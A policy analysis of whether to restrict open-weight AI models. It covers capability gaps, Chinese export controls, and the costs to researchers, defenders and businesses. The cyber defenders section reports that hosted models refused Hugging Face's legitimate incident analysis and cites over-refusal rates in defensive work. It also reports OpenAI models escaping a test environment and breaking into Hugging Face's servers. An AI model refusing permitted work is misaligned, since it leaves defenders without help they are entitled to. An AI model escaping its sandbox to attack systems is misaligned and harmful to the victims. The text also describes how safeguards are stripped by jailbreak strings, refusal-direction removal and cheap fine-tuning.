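The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were, on average, four months behind the best closed models between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared them using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which no closed model had been clearly better, meaning that none scored higher in more than 95% of simulated reruns of the scoring. When Epoch AI compared the scores directly, without allowing for uncertainty, the gap was six months.

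Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot published in April 2026, illustrates the difference. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, from August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, from November 2025). By score alone, it was at least five months behind at release. But its true level could plausibly have been anywhere from 148 to 159, so under the more lenient comparison it can count as matching newer models.

Other measurements differ in what they cover. In April, CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the best American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. AISI's July estimate for hacking alone was four to seven months. Barry's October analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's separate index for hacking. The most recent comparison is AISI's *Kimi K3.1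 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, did about as well as Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest network.

| Measured by | When | What the comparison covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 without allowing for uncertainty |
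| CAISI | April 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | December 2026 | Hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, from release to published weights |

The shorter figures probably understate the gap. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may come from testers running open models through outside hosts that serve them badly. Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, so outside testers can't include them in comparisons.

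The general figure may also be out of date. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 on Epoch AI's index in April and that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November.

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In September, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) listed GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among them. American open-weight models were only slightly behind at the end of 2025, according to a Stanford analysis summarised in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index in August 2025, and a version of DeepSeek's R1 that was ten weeks older scored 142.2, a difference well within the margin of error.

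The Chinese lead has probably grown since then, because Kimi K2.6 scored eleven points higher than gpt-oss-120b. The current lead is hard to express in months. Google published its open-weight Gemma 4 in April 2026, but the model has no score in Epoch AI's table.

### How long would a restriction last?

Under the hypothetical Rule B, a developer gave its model only to vetted laboratories. This kept the model from 198 of 200 dangerous people until a rival published an equally capable one six months later. The table varies that six-month gap. Its last column assumes, as before, that defenders with the model fix a tenth of the remaining software flaws each week.

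| Time until an equal model is free | Share of two years' dangerous use prevented | Flaws fixed by then, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4% | 370 |
| 4 months | 17% | 840 |
| 7 months | 29% | 960 |
| 8 months | 33% | 970 |

Which row applies depends on how advanced the restricted model is. If it equals the best closed models, the measured gaps suggest others will catch up in four to eight months. If it is only slightly better than the best free model, somebody will overtake it much sooner. GLM-5.2 was the strongest free model for hacking for about six weeks, until Kimi K3 came out. GLM-5.3 replaced Kimi K3 a month later, and Kimi K3.1 Pro followed two to three months after that.

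With a shorter gap, Rule B prevents less dangerous use but also less harmless use, because harmless users switch to the free model too. This changes if the government also forbids the free model. Suppose an equally capable free model appears after four months, and the government bars the 300,000 harmless users in its own country from using it for the remaining 20 months. Dangerous people ignore the prohibition. The country then loses about 12,500 months of harmless use for each month of dangerous use it prevents, compared with 4,950 if it had let people switch.

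The closest real case is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to a limited group of defenders in April 2026. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and they consider GLM-5.3 similarly capable. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Barry's index rates GLM-5.3 as equal to closed models from around February, before Mythos Preview existed, which suggests the defenders' head start was longer.

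Attackers can act before a free model is able to find the same flaws, though. Software makers often publish the code of a fix before the update reaches users, and that code shows where the flaw is. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October test in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. So after defenders use a restricted model to find a flaw, attackers may be able to exploit it with a weaker free model before everyone has updated.

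### What could an American rule have done about Kimi K3?

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. In comparisons by the evaluator Arena, Kimi beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which means building the visible part of websites. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it also ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on general text and cost 40% less. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reported that it came just behind the two American leaders on many other benchmarks.

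The Axios headline was too strong when applied to hacking. In the simulated network attack that UK AISI and CAISI ran, Kimi K3 got further than GLM-5.2 but only about 60% as far as the best American models. A model can therefore be close to the frontier in the work most customers pay for while being months behind in hacking, the ability that most worries governments.

No American law could have stopped a Beijing company from putting Kimi K3 online. A US-only rule could have removed the file from Hugging Face, but that would have sent people to Chinese sites such as ModelScope. It could also have forbidden American companies to host the model, but an attacker they turned away could have rented chips in another country. The United States has 72% of the computing power added worldwide since 2022, according to Bogaart and colleagues, but one copy of Kimi K3 needs only about 24 chips. In a 2024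 count, China and the United States together had 49 cloud regions with suitable chips, and the rest of the world had 52.

A rule on hosts also weakens as small models improve, because an attacker who can run a capable model on their own computer may not need a host. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

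American export controls on chips are different because they affect foreign developers before they publish anything. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they have helped to keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, although Chinese companies are finding ways round them. The controls probably delay models like Kimi K3, which gives every other restriction more time to work. Just Security similarly says that export controls in general may gain time but can no longer determine who leads.

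The eleven days between Kimi K3's launch and the release of its weights were also useful, because the two governments could test the model through Moonshot's service. They published their results on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. If they had found something alarming, they could have warned defenders and tried to persuade Moonshot or Beijing to delay the release, but they couldn't have ordered a delay.

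### What has China decided?

Chinese officials have good reasons to like open weights. Free models spread quickly, and developers around the world improve them, which attracts more users. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) adds that releasing open weights helps offset China's shortage of computing power and gives its chipmakers a model to design for. Leading Chinese AI founders think the shortage leaves the country about two years behind the United States.

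In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Kimi K3's launch, President Xi Jinping urged his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but also called for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Ten days earlier, Reuters had reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. One option was to bar their public release.

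On 16 October, China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. The draft would forbid exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure, according to the state-run newspaper Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). An analyst the newspaper interviewed said that "important" large models would need permission. The draft would also forbid exporting technology that generates malicious code and restrict exporting technology that finds vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

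These controls would affect open weights less than the list suggests. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, so GLM-5.3 could stay online. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through APIs, websites and apps. The ministry promised simplified licensing for exports of open-source technology, which suggests that developers might need a licence to publish a new model's weights. It isn't clear when they would have to apply or what would lead officials to refuse.

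The consultation closed on 15 November. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since 16 October, but the rest of the plan depends on the final rules. Cheung and Wang expect three tiers. Developers could release basic models freely, but would have to submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. This would resemble DeepSeek's company tiers, except that officials would make the final decision.

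*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that Chinese companies have kept releasing open models, even though people have expected China to close them since DeepSeek's R1 appeared in January 2025. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro after the draft came out. Money may give companies a stronger reason to close their models than government policy does. By April, some Chinese companies had begun to keep their newest weights private, and The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* predicts a mixture of open and closed models.

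### What would happen if the main publishers closed their best models?

In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reads the October draft as a possible turn away from China's long support for open weights. He examines what this would mean for other countries' AI sovereignty, their ability to use AI without depending on a foreign power.

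If China stopped publishing models, attackers would still have the ones they had already downloaded, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, which would remain the best free model until somebody published a better one. Restrictions on who can use a stronger model could then stay effective for much longer than four to eight months. The companies best able to undo them would be American, since OpenAI, Google and Meta already have stronger models and could publish one whenever they chose. An American rule on publishing would therefore do far more if China also stopped.

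Many other governments would lose models that their own projects build on. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by one of Chilukuri's co-authors on an index of government-backed AI projects, counts 50 projects to build language models outside the United States and China. Of the 40 that disclose their method, 19 start from an existing open-weight model, 17 train from scratch and four do both, so 23 depend at least partly on somebody else's weights.

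These governments could keep using their existing copies, which would slowly become outdated, or pay for hosted access. China's draft leaves hosted access open, but a country that relies on it can lose service overnight, as foreign users of Fable 5 did. Downloaded weights avoid that risk but don't make a country independent. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that if Europe adopted Chinese open models uncritically, it would only swap one dependency for another, because it would still need China for the next version.

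Some Americans see the same dependence as a reason to publish more. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalising open models at home would hand leadership to other countries. Hedlin wants the government to make safer open-weight models a national priority. Safer American models could protect ordinary users and companies, but they would do little to stop criminals, who can choose whichever free model refuses the fewest requests.

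### Does restriction push people towards less visible models?

Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argued in an April 2026 paper, *The Open-Weight Paradox*, that restrictions can move risk instead of reducing it. If people lose access and get no supervised alternative, he expects them to use unapproved tools, depend more on foreign cloud services or switch to providers outside Western regulation. Authorities would then see less of what people do with AI.

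Gomes's evidence comes mostly from other kinds of restriction. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in eight months. At $32,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, enough to run about 200 copies of Kimi K3. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research company Gartner, 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. Gomes also cites the two million models on Hugging Face and the free programs that run compressed models on ordinary computers.

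These figures make evasion plausible, but none of them measures what people do after they lose access to a model's weights. The smuggling case doesn't show how many would-be buyers gave up, and the survey counts organisations without measuring how much their staff used the tools. The advertisements for rival models show only that their developers expected customers to move. It is therefore still a conjecture that use would move to places with less oversight. Someone could test this by comparing traffic to other models before, during and after the nineteen-day shutdown of Fable 5.

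A restriction may reduce misuse even if some people switch to another model. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model on a monitored host, which stops 30% of them, so 700 succeed. After a restriction, some of the 1,000 switch to an equally capable model that nobody monitors, and the rest give up. Misuse increases only if more than 700 switch. More generally, under these assumptions, a restriction increases misuse only if the share of people who switch is larger than the share who succeeded before.

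Gomes's argument is therefore strongest against closing a well-monitored service. It is much weaker against limits on downloading weights, because nobody monitors a model on a private machine. Without monitoring, *c* is zero, so the number of successful misusers can't rise, though some may move to a country where the police have more trouble finding them.

Gomes also points out that closed models have some of the same weaknesses. In an experiment he cites, researchers removed a hosted OpenAI model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten examples through the company's API, for less than $0.20. But a host can still shut down the fine-tuned model.

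He accepts some forms of control. He thinks monitored cloud services with subsidised access would let auditors see what more users are doing, and he would prefer to build safeguards into chips, so that weights could circulate widely while the hardware checked how people used them. That would require an international institution with functions like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The case against one country acting alone can therefore also support coordinated action by several countries.

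### What would an agreement between states require?

Biological weapons may be the easiest danger to agree on. An epidemic that started with a model published in Beijing or San Francisco could reach both cities within days. Governments want good hacking tools for their own spies, but almost all have renounced biological weapons in a convention that has been in force since 1975. An agreement on biology would also burden developers less, because dangerous virology is easier to filter out of the training data than hacking skills. China's October draft already includes technology for working with disease-causing microbes.

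The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it secretly for years. A promise not to publish certain weights would be easier to monitor, because any violation would be public. But by the time other governments noticed, people would already have copies, so the agreement would need a check before publication.

The United States and China have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they also set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, AsiaOne reported. The channel could help the two governments limit the damage from a dangerous release. A shared release threshold would go further, since both would have to agree in advance which models no one may release to the general public.

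Governments would first need a common test. Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones range from four to eight months, partly because testers choose different tasks, and a developer whose model is near the limit would argue for the test it passes. The Kimi K3 assessment is a hopeful precedent, since two governments finished it within a week of the launch. But it relied on a few tests, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and testing a hosted model doesn't show what attackers could do after fine-tuning it. Testers would need the weights to find that out, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to want the other's institute to have them. Each government could instead test its own companies' models with shared methods and let foreign experts check the results.

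The limit should also be set at an absolute level of danger. If it moved with the best free model, as DeepSeek's tiers do, one careless release would permit everyone else to publish equally dangerous models. But as The Wire China notes, without reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities, officials applying an absolute limit will sometimes get it wrong, and a dangerous model that passes will spread everywhere.

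Finally, the agreement would have to cover nearly every developer that can reach the limit. Suppose six can, and each has an independent 30% chance of publishing such a model within a year. Without an agreement, the chance that at least one does is 88%. If three join and comply, it falls only to 66%. If five do, it falls to 30%, so most of the benefit comes from the last few to join.

China would probably ask for something in return, because a country that relies on free models to win users abroad would lose more from a ban on publishing the most capable ones. Such a country would lose much less from a limit that covered only dangerous biology. A staged approach like the one Özcan and colleagues propose could help with other dangers, if governments agreed on the evidence a developer must show before each wider release.

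## What would researchers, defenders and businesses lose?

A hosted service is enough for people who only need a model's answers, but people need the weights to study the inside of the model, run it without an internet connection or keep the same version for ten years. In the invented Rule B, a hosted version prevented most of the loss because most of the people shut out could do without the weights. The loss under a real rule would depend on how many of the people it shuts out need the weights.

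The table gives a rough judgement for four groups. The use ban in the table is the kind American officials have discussed, which would cover Chinese models in one country.

| Group | Release ban | Use ban on Chinese models | Restricted access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Nobody outside the developer can study the model's insides | Lose the strongest open models but can study others | Small cost for approved laboratories, large cost for students and independents |
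| Cyber defenders | Depend on a host's filters and approval | Lose a fallback that attackers keep | Large security companies get the model first |
| Businesses | No rival hosts, so probably higher prices | Pay more or accept a weaker model | Prices depend on how many hosts get approval |
| Users in poorer countries | Depend on foreign hosts | No direct effect elsewhere | Probably wait longest for approval |

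### Researchers

Researchers now routinely use open-weight models. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) identified the models used in 74,029 papers on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle text. Of the papers published since 2023, 53.6% used at least one open-weight language model, 47.8% used a closed one from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and many used both.

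Researchers lose access to a closed model when its provider shuts it down. Among papers that used closed models, 71.6% relied on at least one version that the provider had since marked for retirement, and 34.3% on at least one it had already shut down. For 1,348 papers, providers had shut down every closed model used, so nobody can repeat those experiments through an official service. Researchers who keep a downloaded copy of a model's weights don't have this problem. A host could also solve it by promising to run old versions for years, but that would be expensive. Even with the weights, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can redo a model's training without the data and code.

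Some safety research requires access to a model's weights, the numbers inside it. In 2023 Andy Zou and co-authors used the weights of Vicuna, a small open model, to calculate strings of near-gibberish that made it answer harmful requests. The same strings often worked on hosted models, including ChatGPT, so open weights helped expose a flaw in closed models. A year later, Andy Arditi and co-authors studied 13 open models and found that refusals depended largely on one pattern of internal activity. The finding helped explain why safeguards are so fragile, but also gave everyone a cheap way to remove them.

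A hosted service can supply part of this. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research project, lets scientists run experiments on the internal activity of large models without their own chips. But the models it hosts are open-weight. A closed developer that offered the same access would reveal a lot about how its model works.

Most academic work uses small models. The median open-weight model in the papers Dong and colleagues examined had 8 billion weights, about a hundredth as many as GLM-5.3. A release ban on only the most capable models would therefore not affect most current research. It would hurt researchers testing whether findings from small models hold for the most dangerous ones, a question safety researchers particularly need to answer.

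A ban on using Chinese models outside China would disrupt studies that compare several model families more than studies that use only one. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific articles and found 157,446 that used language models. Of those from the first half of 2026 that used a single family, 44.0% chose an open-weight family, and half of these chose Qwen. After statistical adjustment, Chinese open-weight models appeared in 37.1% of single-family papers from Chinese institutions but only 9.2% of those with no visible link to China, so the ban would take away the main tool of about one in eleven of the latter. Of the studies that compared several families, 62.1% included Qwen. The ban would also hinder safety tests of Chinese models unless it exempted research, as the proposed China FIREWALL Act does for security research.

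### Cyber defenders

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's servers. Brookings attributes the intrusion to OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried hosted models, but the logs were full of real attack commands and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

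Having the weights helped Hugging Face in two ways. GLM-5.2 did the work, though an approved account with looser filters on a hosted model might have done as well. Anthropic's Defense Access tier, for example, now covers incident response, but a two-day wait for approval is long during an attack. Having the weights also let the company keep the stolen passwords in the logs on its own machines, which is much harder to ensure with a hosted model. Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, and adds that this isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It has an interest in open models because distributing them is its business.

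A use ban on Chinese models would have required Hugging Face to get an exemption or use an American substitute, probably a weaker one, without hindering the attacker.

Refusals of this kind used to be common. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests that student teams had made while defending computers in an American competition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the time, GPT-4o 10.2%, and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%. Across the three models, the refusal rate was 43.8% for system hardening (closing off a computer's weak points) and 34.3% for malware analysis. These models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The study also comes from Scale AI, which signed the July industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

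Students who mentioned that they had authorisation were refused more often (21.8%) than those who didn't (11.6%), possibly because attackers often make the same claim. A defender can't fix this by explaining more. The host can avoid the problem by checking the user's identity outside the conversation and then changing the filters.

Defenders without approval can be left with much weaker models. When Anthropic gave selected organisations Mythos Preview in April 2026 under Project Glasswing, everyone else had to use public models. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), GLM-5.2, one of the best Chinese models in the period studied, got less than half of Mythos Preview's score on ExploitBench.

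### Businesses

For most companies, the main attraction of open models is price. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models. Between May and September 2025, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23, while open models reached about 90% of the closed models' performance. At those prices, a company that used a billion tokens a day would save about $595,000 a year by switching to open models. The study estimated that the world could save about $25 billion a year.

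The $25 billion is what customers could have saved by switching to open models, but at the time closed models still handled about 80% of the tokens. *State of AI* (2026), an analysis by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use, and that customers kept closed models for their most valuable tasks. A company that pays eight times as much may have a good reason, so $25 billion is probably too high. By July 2026, however, the closed models of the four leading American developers had only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic, though their total use was still growing. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so they aren't typical.

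All of these customers used hosted models. A company doesn't need the weights to get the low price, but several competing hosts do. If one host charges too much, its customers can switch to another that offers the same model. A release ban would end that competition, but restricted access could preserve much of it if the developer gave the weights to, say, ten vetted hosts and let them set their own prices.

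Other benefits do require a copy of the model's weights. Brookings gives the example of a search and rescue drone, which has to respond without waiting for a distant server and keep working when the connection fails. A company with its own copy also avoids the risk of suddenly losing access, as Fable 5's customers did for nineteen days.

Much of the other evidence comes from people with a commercial interest in the issue. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that executives at the software companies Kong and Mozilla found leading models too expensive for routine work, and that Mozilla's executive said open-weight models could be up to 50 times cheaper. Both companies signed the industry letter. JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer at a venture capital firm, wrote in an article for the Atlantic Council that the startup investor Y Combinator had surveyed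 founders in its network, and nearly half of those who replied used open-weight models in their products. Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies cited the survey to argue that cutting off foreign models would act as "a tax on intelligence".

A use ban on Chinese models would affect a large part of the market. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 2.04 billion downloads of leading open language models by March 2026, of which 1.15 billion were of Chinese models. By February, 70% of new adapted versions were based on Chinese models. Lambert and Brand campaign for American open models and want the gap to alarm people, but their data are public. A bigger weakness is that downloads overstate the number of users. The count of adapted versions also doesn't show how many are any good.

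### Users in poorer countries

Gomes argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that open weights are one of the few ways for poorer countries to control their own AI. He cites a count in which only 39 countries had public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those had centres that offered graphics chips. A ministry in any other country can either adapt a small model to the local language and run it on an ordinary server, or send its citizens' data abroad.

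The measured evidence is less favourable, at least for research, where rich countries currently seem to make more use of open weights. Dong and colleagues compared countries' use of each type of model with their income. Countries where the share of papers using open-weight language models was ten percentage points higher tended to have 20–33% higher income per person. Among the 20 countries with the most papers, Brazil had the lowest share, at 23%. Use of closed models had the weakest link with income of any type, presumably because a user needs only an internet connection and a way to pay.

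But poorer countries relied more on older models such as Google's BERT (2018), which are also free to download and small enough to run on cheap computers. By 2025, countries where the share of papers using these models was ten percentage points higher were on average 26% poorer. A release rule that exempted small models would protect most of this work. Academic papers don't record what clinics, schools and small companies use, though.

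Hosted access is also getting cheaper. Gomes cites an estimate that the price of using a model that performs as well as GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell more than 280-fold in two years. Users still depend on the companies that host the models, however.

### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that Microsoft led the industry letter of 24 July, which 235 companies and organisations signed. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that nobody can recall them once they are released. They oppose a ban because they argue that open weights help defenders and spread power more widely.

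The letter argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities" to find weaknesses and respond to attacks. The argument is strong because any organisation with a computer has something to protect, and no developer can vet them all. Access rules also restrict defenders more than attackers, who can use stolen accounts or foreign models. And when one team finds a flaw in shared software, the fix protects everyone who installs it.

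The letter warns that if a few companies run all the advanced models, one break-in or bad decision can affect everyone at once. Those companies would also decide who may use AI and for what. Two events that summer support these concerns. One government order cut off every Fable 5 customer in the world, and one company's filters stopped Hugging Face from investigating a crime committed against it.

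Amodei replied three days later in the post on Anthropic's website. He agreed that open weights widen access, increase competition and give customers more control, and he called models without dangerous abilities a public good. He rejected the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more.

His main example is biology, where he fears that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with materials that are easy to buy. Defenders would then have to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine and get it to billions of people, which he expects to take years even if everything goes well. Software companies, by contrast, can send a fix to millions of computers overnight. Giving both sides the same model wouldn't make them equal in biology, because the model speeds up only part of the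 defenders' work.

The letter doesn't mention biology. Its closest answer is a call for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Its supporters could point to Active Site's laboratory trial, in which novices with AI models did no better overall than novices with the internet. But if governments wait for a demonstrated harm in biology, that harm could be an epidemic. A better answer is that developers can filter dangerous virology out of the training data and still publish the weights. That would preserve nearly everything the letter's supporters value, and Amodei would presumably accept it if the filtering worked. The two sides would then disagree only about models that keep dangerous abilities.

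For those models, the letter is more convincing on hacking, and Amodei is more convincing on biology. Even on hacking, the letter shows only that defenders need strong models, not that everybody should have the weights. Broad hosted access would meet much of the defenders' need if approval were quick and small organisations could get it.

### What evidence would settle the dispute?

The number of flaws a model finds isn't enough to determine whether publishing it reduces hacking, because attackers would never have used most of those flaws. Suppose that each month after a model is published, defenders fix 500 more flaws and attackers carry out 20 more successful attacks. If attackers would have exploited 2% of the fixed flaws, the fixes prevent 10 attacks, fewer than publication causes. At 10%, the fixes prevent 50, and publication reduces attacks overall. Researchers therefore need to know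 how often attackers exploit each kind of flaw, how quickly users install fixes, and how much damage the attacks do.

Project Glasswing could provide some of this, because some organisations got a powerful model on a known date and others didn't. But Anthropic chose the participants, who were probably better at security to begin with. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes roughly 50 partners in the first group and about 150 more in the second. Comparing the two groups during the weeks when only the first had access would be fairer than comparing either with the general public. Holding a lottery among qualified applicants whenever they outnumber the places would be better still.

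That would measure the value of early access for defenders. Researchers would also have to track attacks before and after a major release such as GLM-5.3 to judge open weights. The letter's case would be stronger if organisations without privileged access became safer afterwards, and weaker if attacks rose faster than repairs.

For biology, the most useful evidence would come from larger laboratory trials with harmless stand-ins for dangerous organisms. A trial would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 7%, the rate without AI in Active Site's trial, to 14%. It should include trained biologists as well as novices, and use models without safeguards. Another trial should measure how much time the same models save people who develop vaccines or detect outbreaks. If the models saved attackers months but defenders only days, Amodei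 would be right even if both had free access.

Amodei wants rigorous testing to answer these questions before a model is released. Tests can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but not how fast hospitals will install a fix or how long it will take to build a vaccine factory.

### Who gains from restrictions?

Sellers of closed models would gain from losing cheap competitors. Brookings warns that if a few such companies dominate, they may also capture their regulators and get rules that keep newcomers out. It compares a ban on Chinese models with American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which in its view have raised prices and slowed innovation at home. Anthropic is the obvious company to suspect of wanting a ban for this reason, but Amodei denied ever having advocated one when he answered criticism from Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic’s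 Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp*).

The companies that signed have interests too. Free models encourage more people to buy chips, which Nvidia, AMD and Intel make. Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out servers. Together AI and Fireworks AI host open models for paying customers, Meta and Mistral publish them, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in companies that use them. The letter also defends distillation, which mostly helps developers who are behind. But self-interest doesn't explain every position, since OpenAI and Google also signed, and they earn most of their AI revenue from closed models.

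Both sides have money at stake, so it is more useful to look at which rules would protect companies that sell closed models. Banning the use of Chinese models would remove competitors whether or not their models were dangerous. Requiring tests for both open and closed models would be fairer, but the cost could still favour large companies. A $2 million evaluation would cost a company with $10 billion in annual revenue 0.02% of that revenue, and a company with $10 million 20%. Amodei supports exempting less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, and this would remove most of the burden on smaller developers.

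Restricted access can distort competition in another way. A security company with early access to a powerful model can offer its clients something that its rivals can't. If the developer chooses which companies get access, it also helps decide which ones succeed in a market other than its own.

### Who would choose the approved users?

Even government agencies can wait a long time for approval. CISA, the American cyber defence agency, got full access to Mythos Preview only in June 2026, about two months after the announcement, according to unnamed sources in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). After the export order that month, the companies Dragos and Cisco kept their access to the preview, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was left without it, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin,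 2026). The EU got access three months later (*The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, Euronews, 2026).

Researchers may need approval twice, from the programme that grants access and from their own university. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten programmes that give academics hosted models or computing power. Half accepted only certain types of institution, six didn't state how long access would last, and seven published nothing about whether anyone had used it. Lavinda, a chemist, also described her own case. Her team had won 25 places on a hosted service, but her university required a review even of free AI tools. Eighteen days after asking, she had a ticket number but no answer. This is one case, and the paper doesn't measure how often applicants are refused. A university would probably take at least as long to approve model weights that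 it had to protect from theft.

Studies of other restricted materials suggest that some researchers would wait longer than others for access. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) warns that unclear rules about who counts as a "qualified researcher" favour institutions with lawyers and administrators to handle applications. *Causal evidence of racial and institutional biases in accessing paywalled articles* (2025) reports bias in who gets papers and scientific data. A developer that judged applicants by reputation could easily repeat both problems.

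Working at a prestigious institution is also weak evidence of good intentions. In September 2026, Anthropic reported disrupting several attempts by scientists to use its models for research that could contribute to biological weapons, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Report Says Company Blocked Possible Use of AI Model* (2026).

Developers know their models best, but they have reasons to turn away competitors and critics. A safety researcher who plans to publish a model's failures shouldn't need permission from the company that made it. Governments can check criminal records and intelligence, but they tend to favour their own citizens and can use access as leverage in negotiations. An independent body could decide who gets access, using published criteria and evidence from the developer and the government. It would need members from several countries and enough technical staff to judge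 an unusual project on its merits.

The easiest way to reduce these losses is to require approval for fewer models. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion weights accounted for about 75% of downloads, so exempting them would not affect most current use. But size is an imperfect guide to danger, because small models keep improving and a specialised biology model can be dangerous even if a chatbot of the same size would be harmless. The exemption should therefore depend on test results, and size should only determine which general models can skip the tests.

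Appeals would correct some wrongful refusals. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a model, 9,990 of them harmless, and reviewers wrongly refuse 5% of the harmless applicants, or about 500 people. If all of them appealed and a second panel corrected four-fifths of the errors, about 100 would remain shut out. The second panel must have different members and a deadline, and it should give reasons unless these would reveal how to cheat the check. Some dangerous applicants will appeal too, so the panel should ask for new evidence, such as a supervisor's confirmation, before reversing a refusal.

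The reviewers should also publish how many people apply, how many they refuse and how long decisions take, broken down by country and type of institution. Lavinda suggests recording how many awards people use and how soon. An independent student could qualify through a sponsor who takes responsibility for the work, or use the model on a supervised server. All of this costs money, and Özcan and colleagues note that such arrangements need continuing investment, monitoring and infrastructure. Charging applicants would exclude many of the people that appeals and sponsors were meant to help, so developers or governments should pay.
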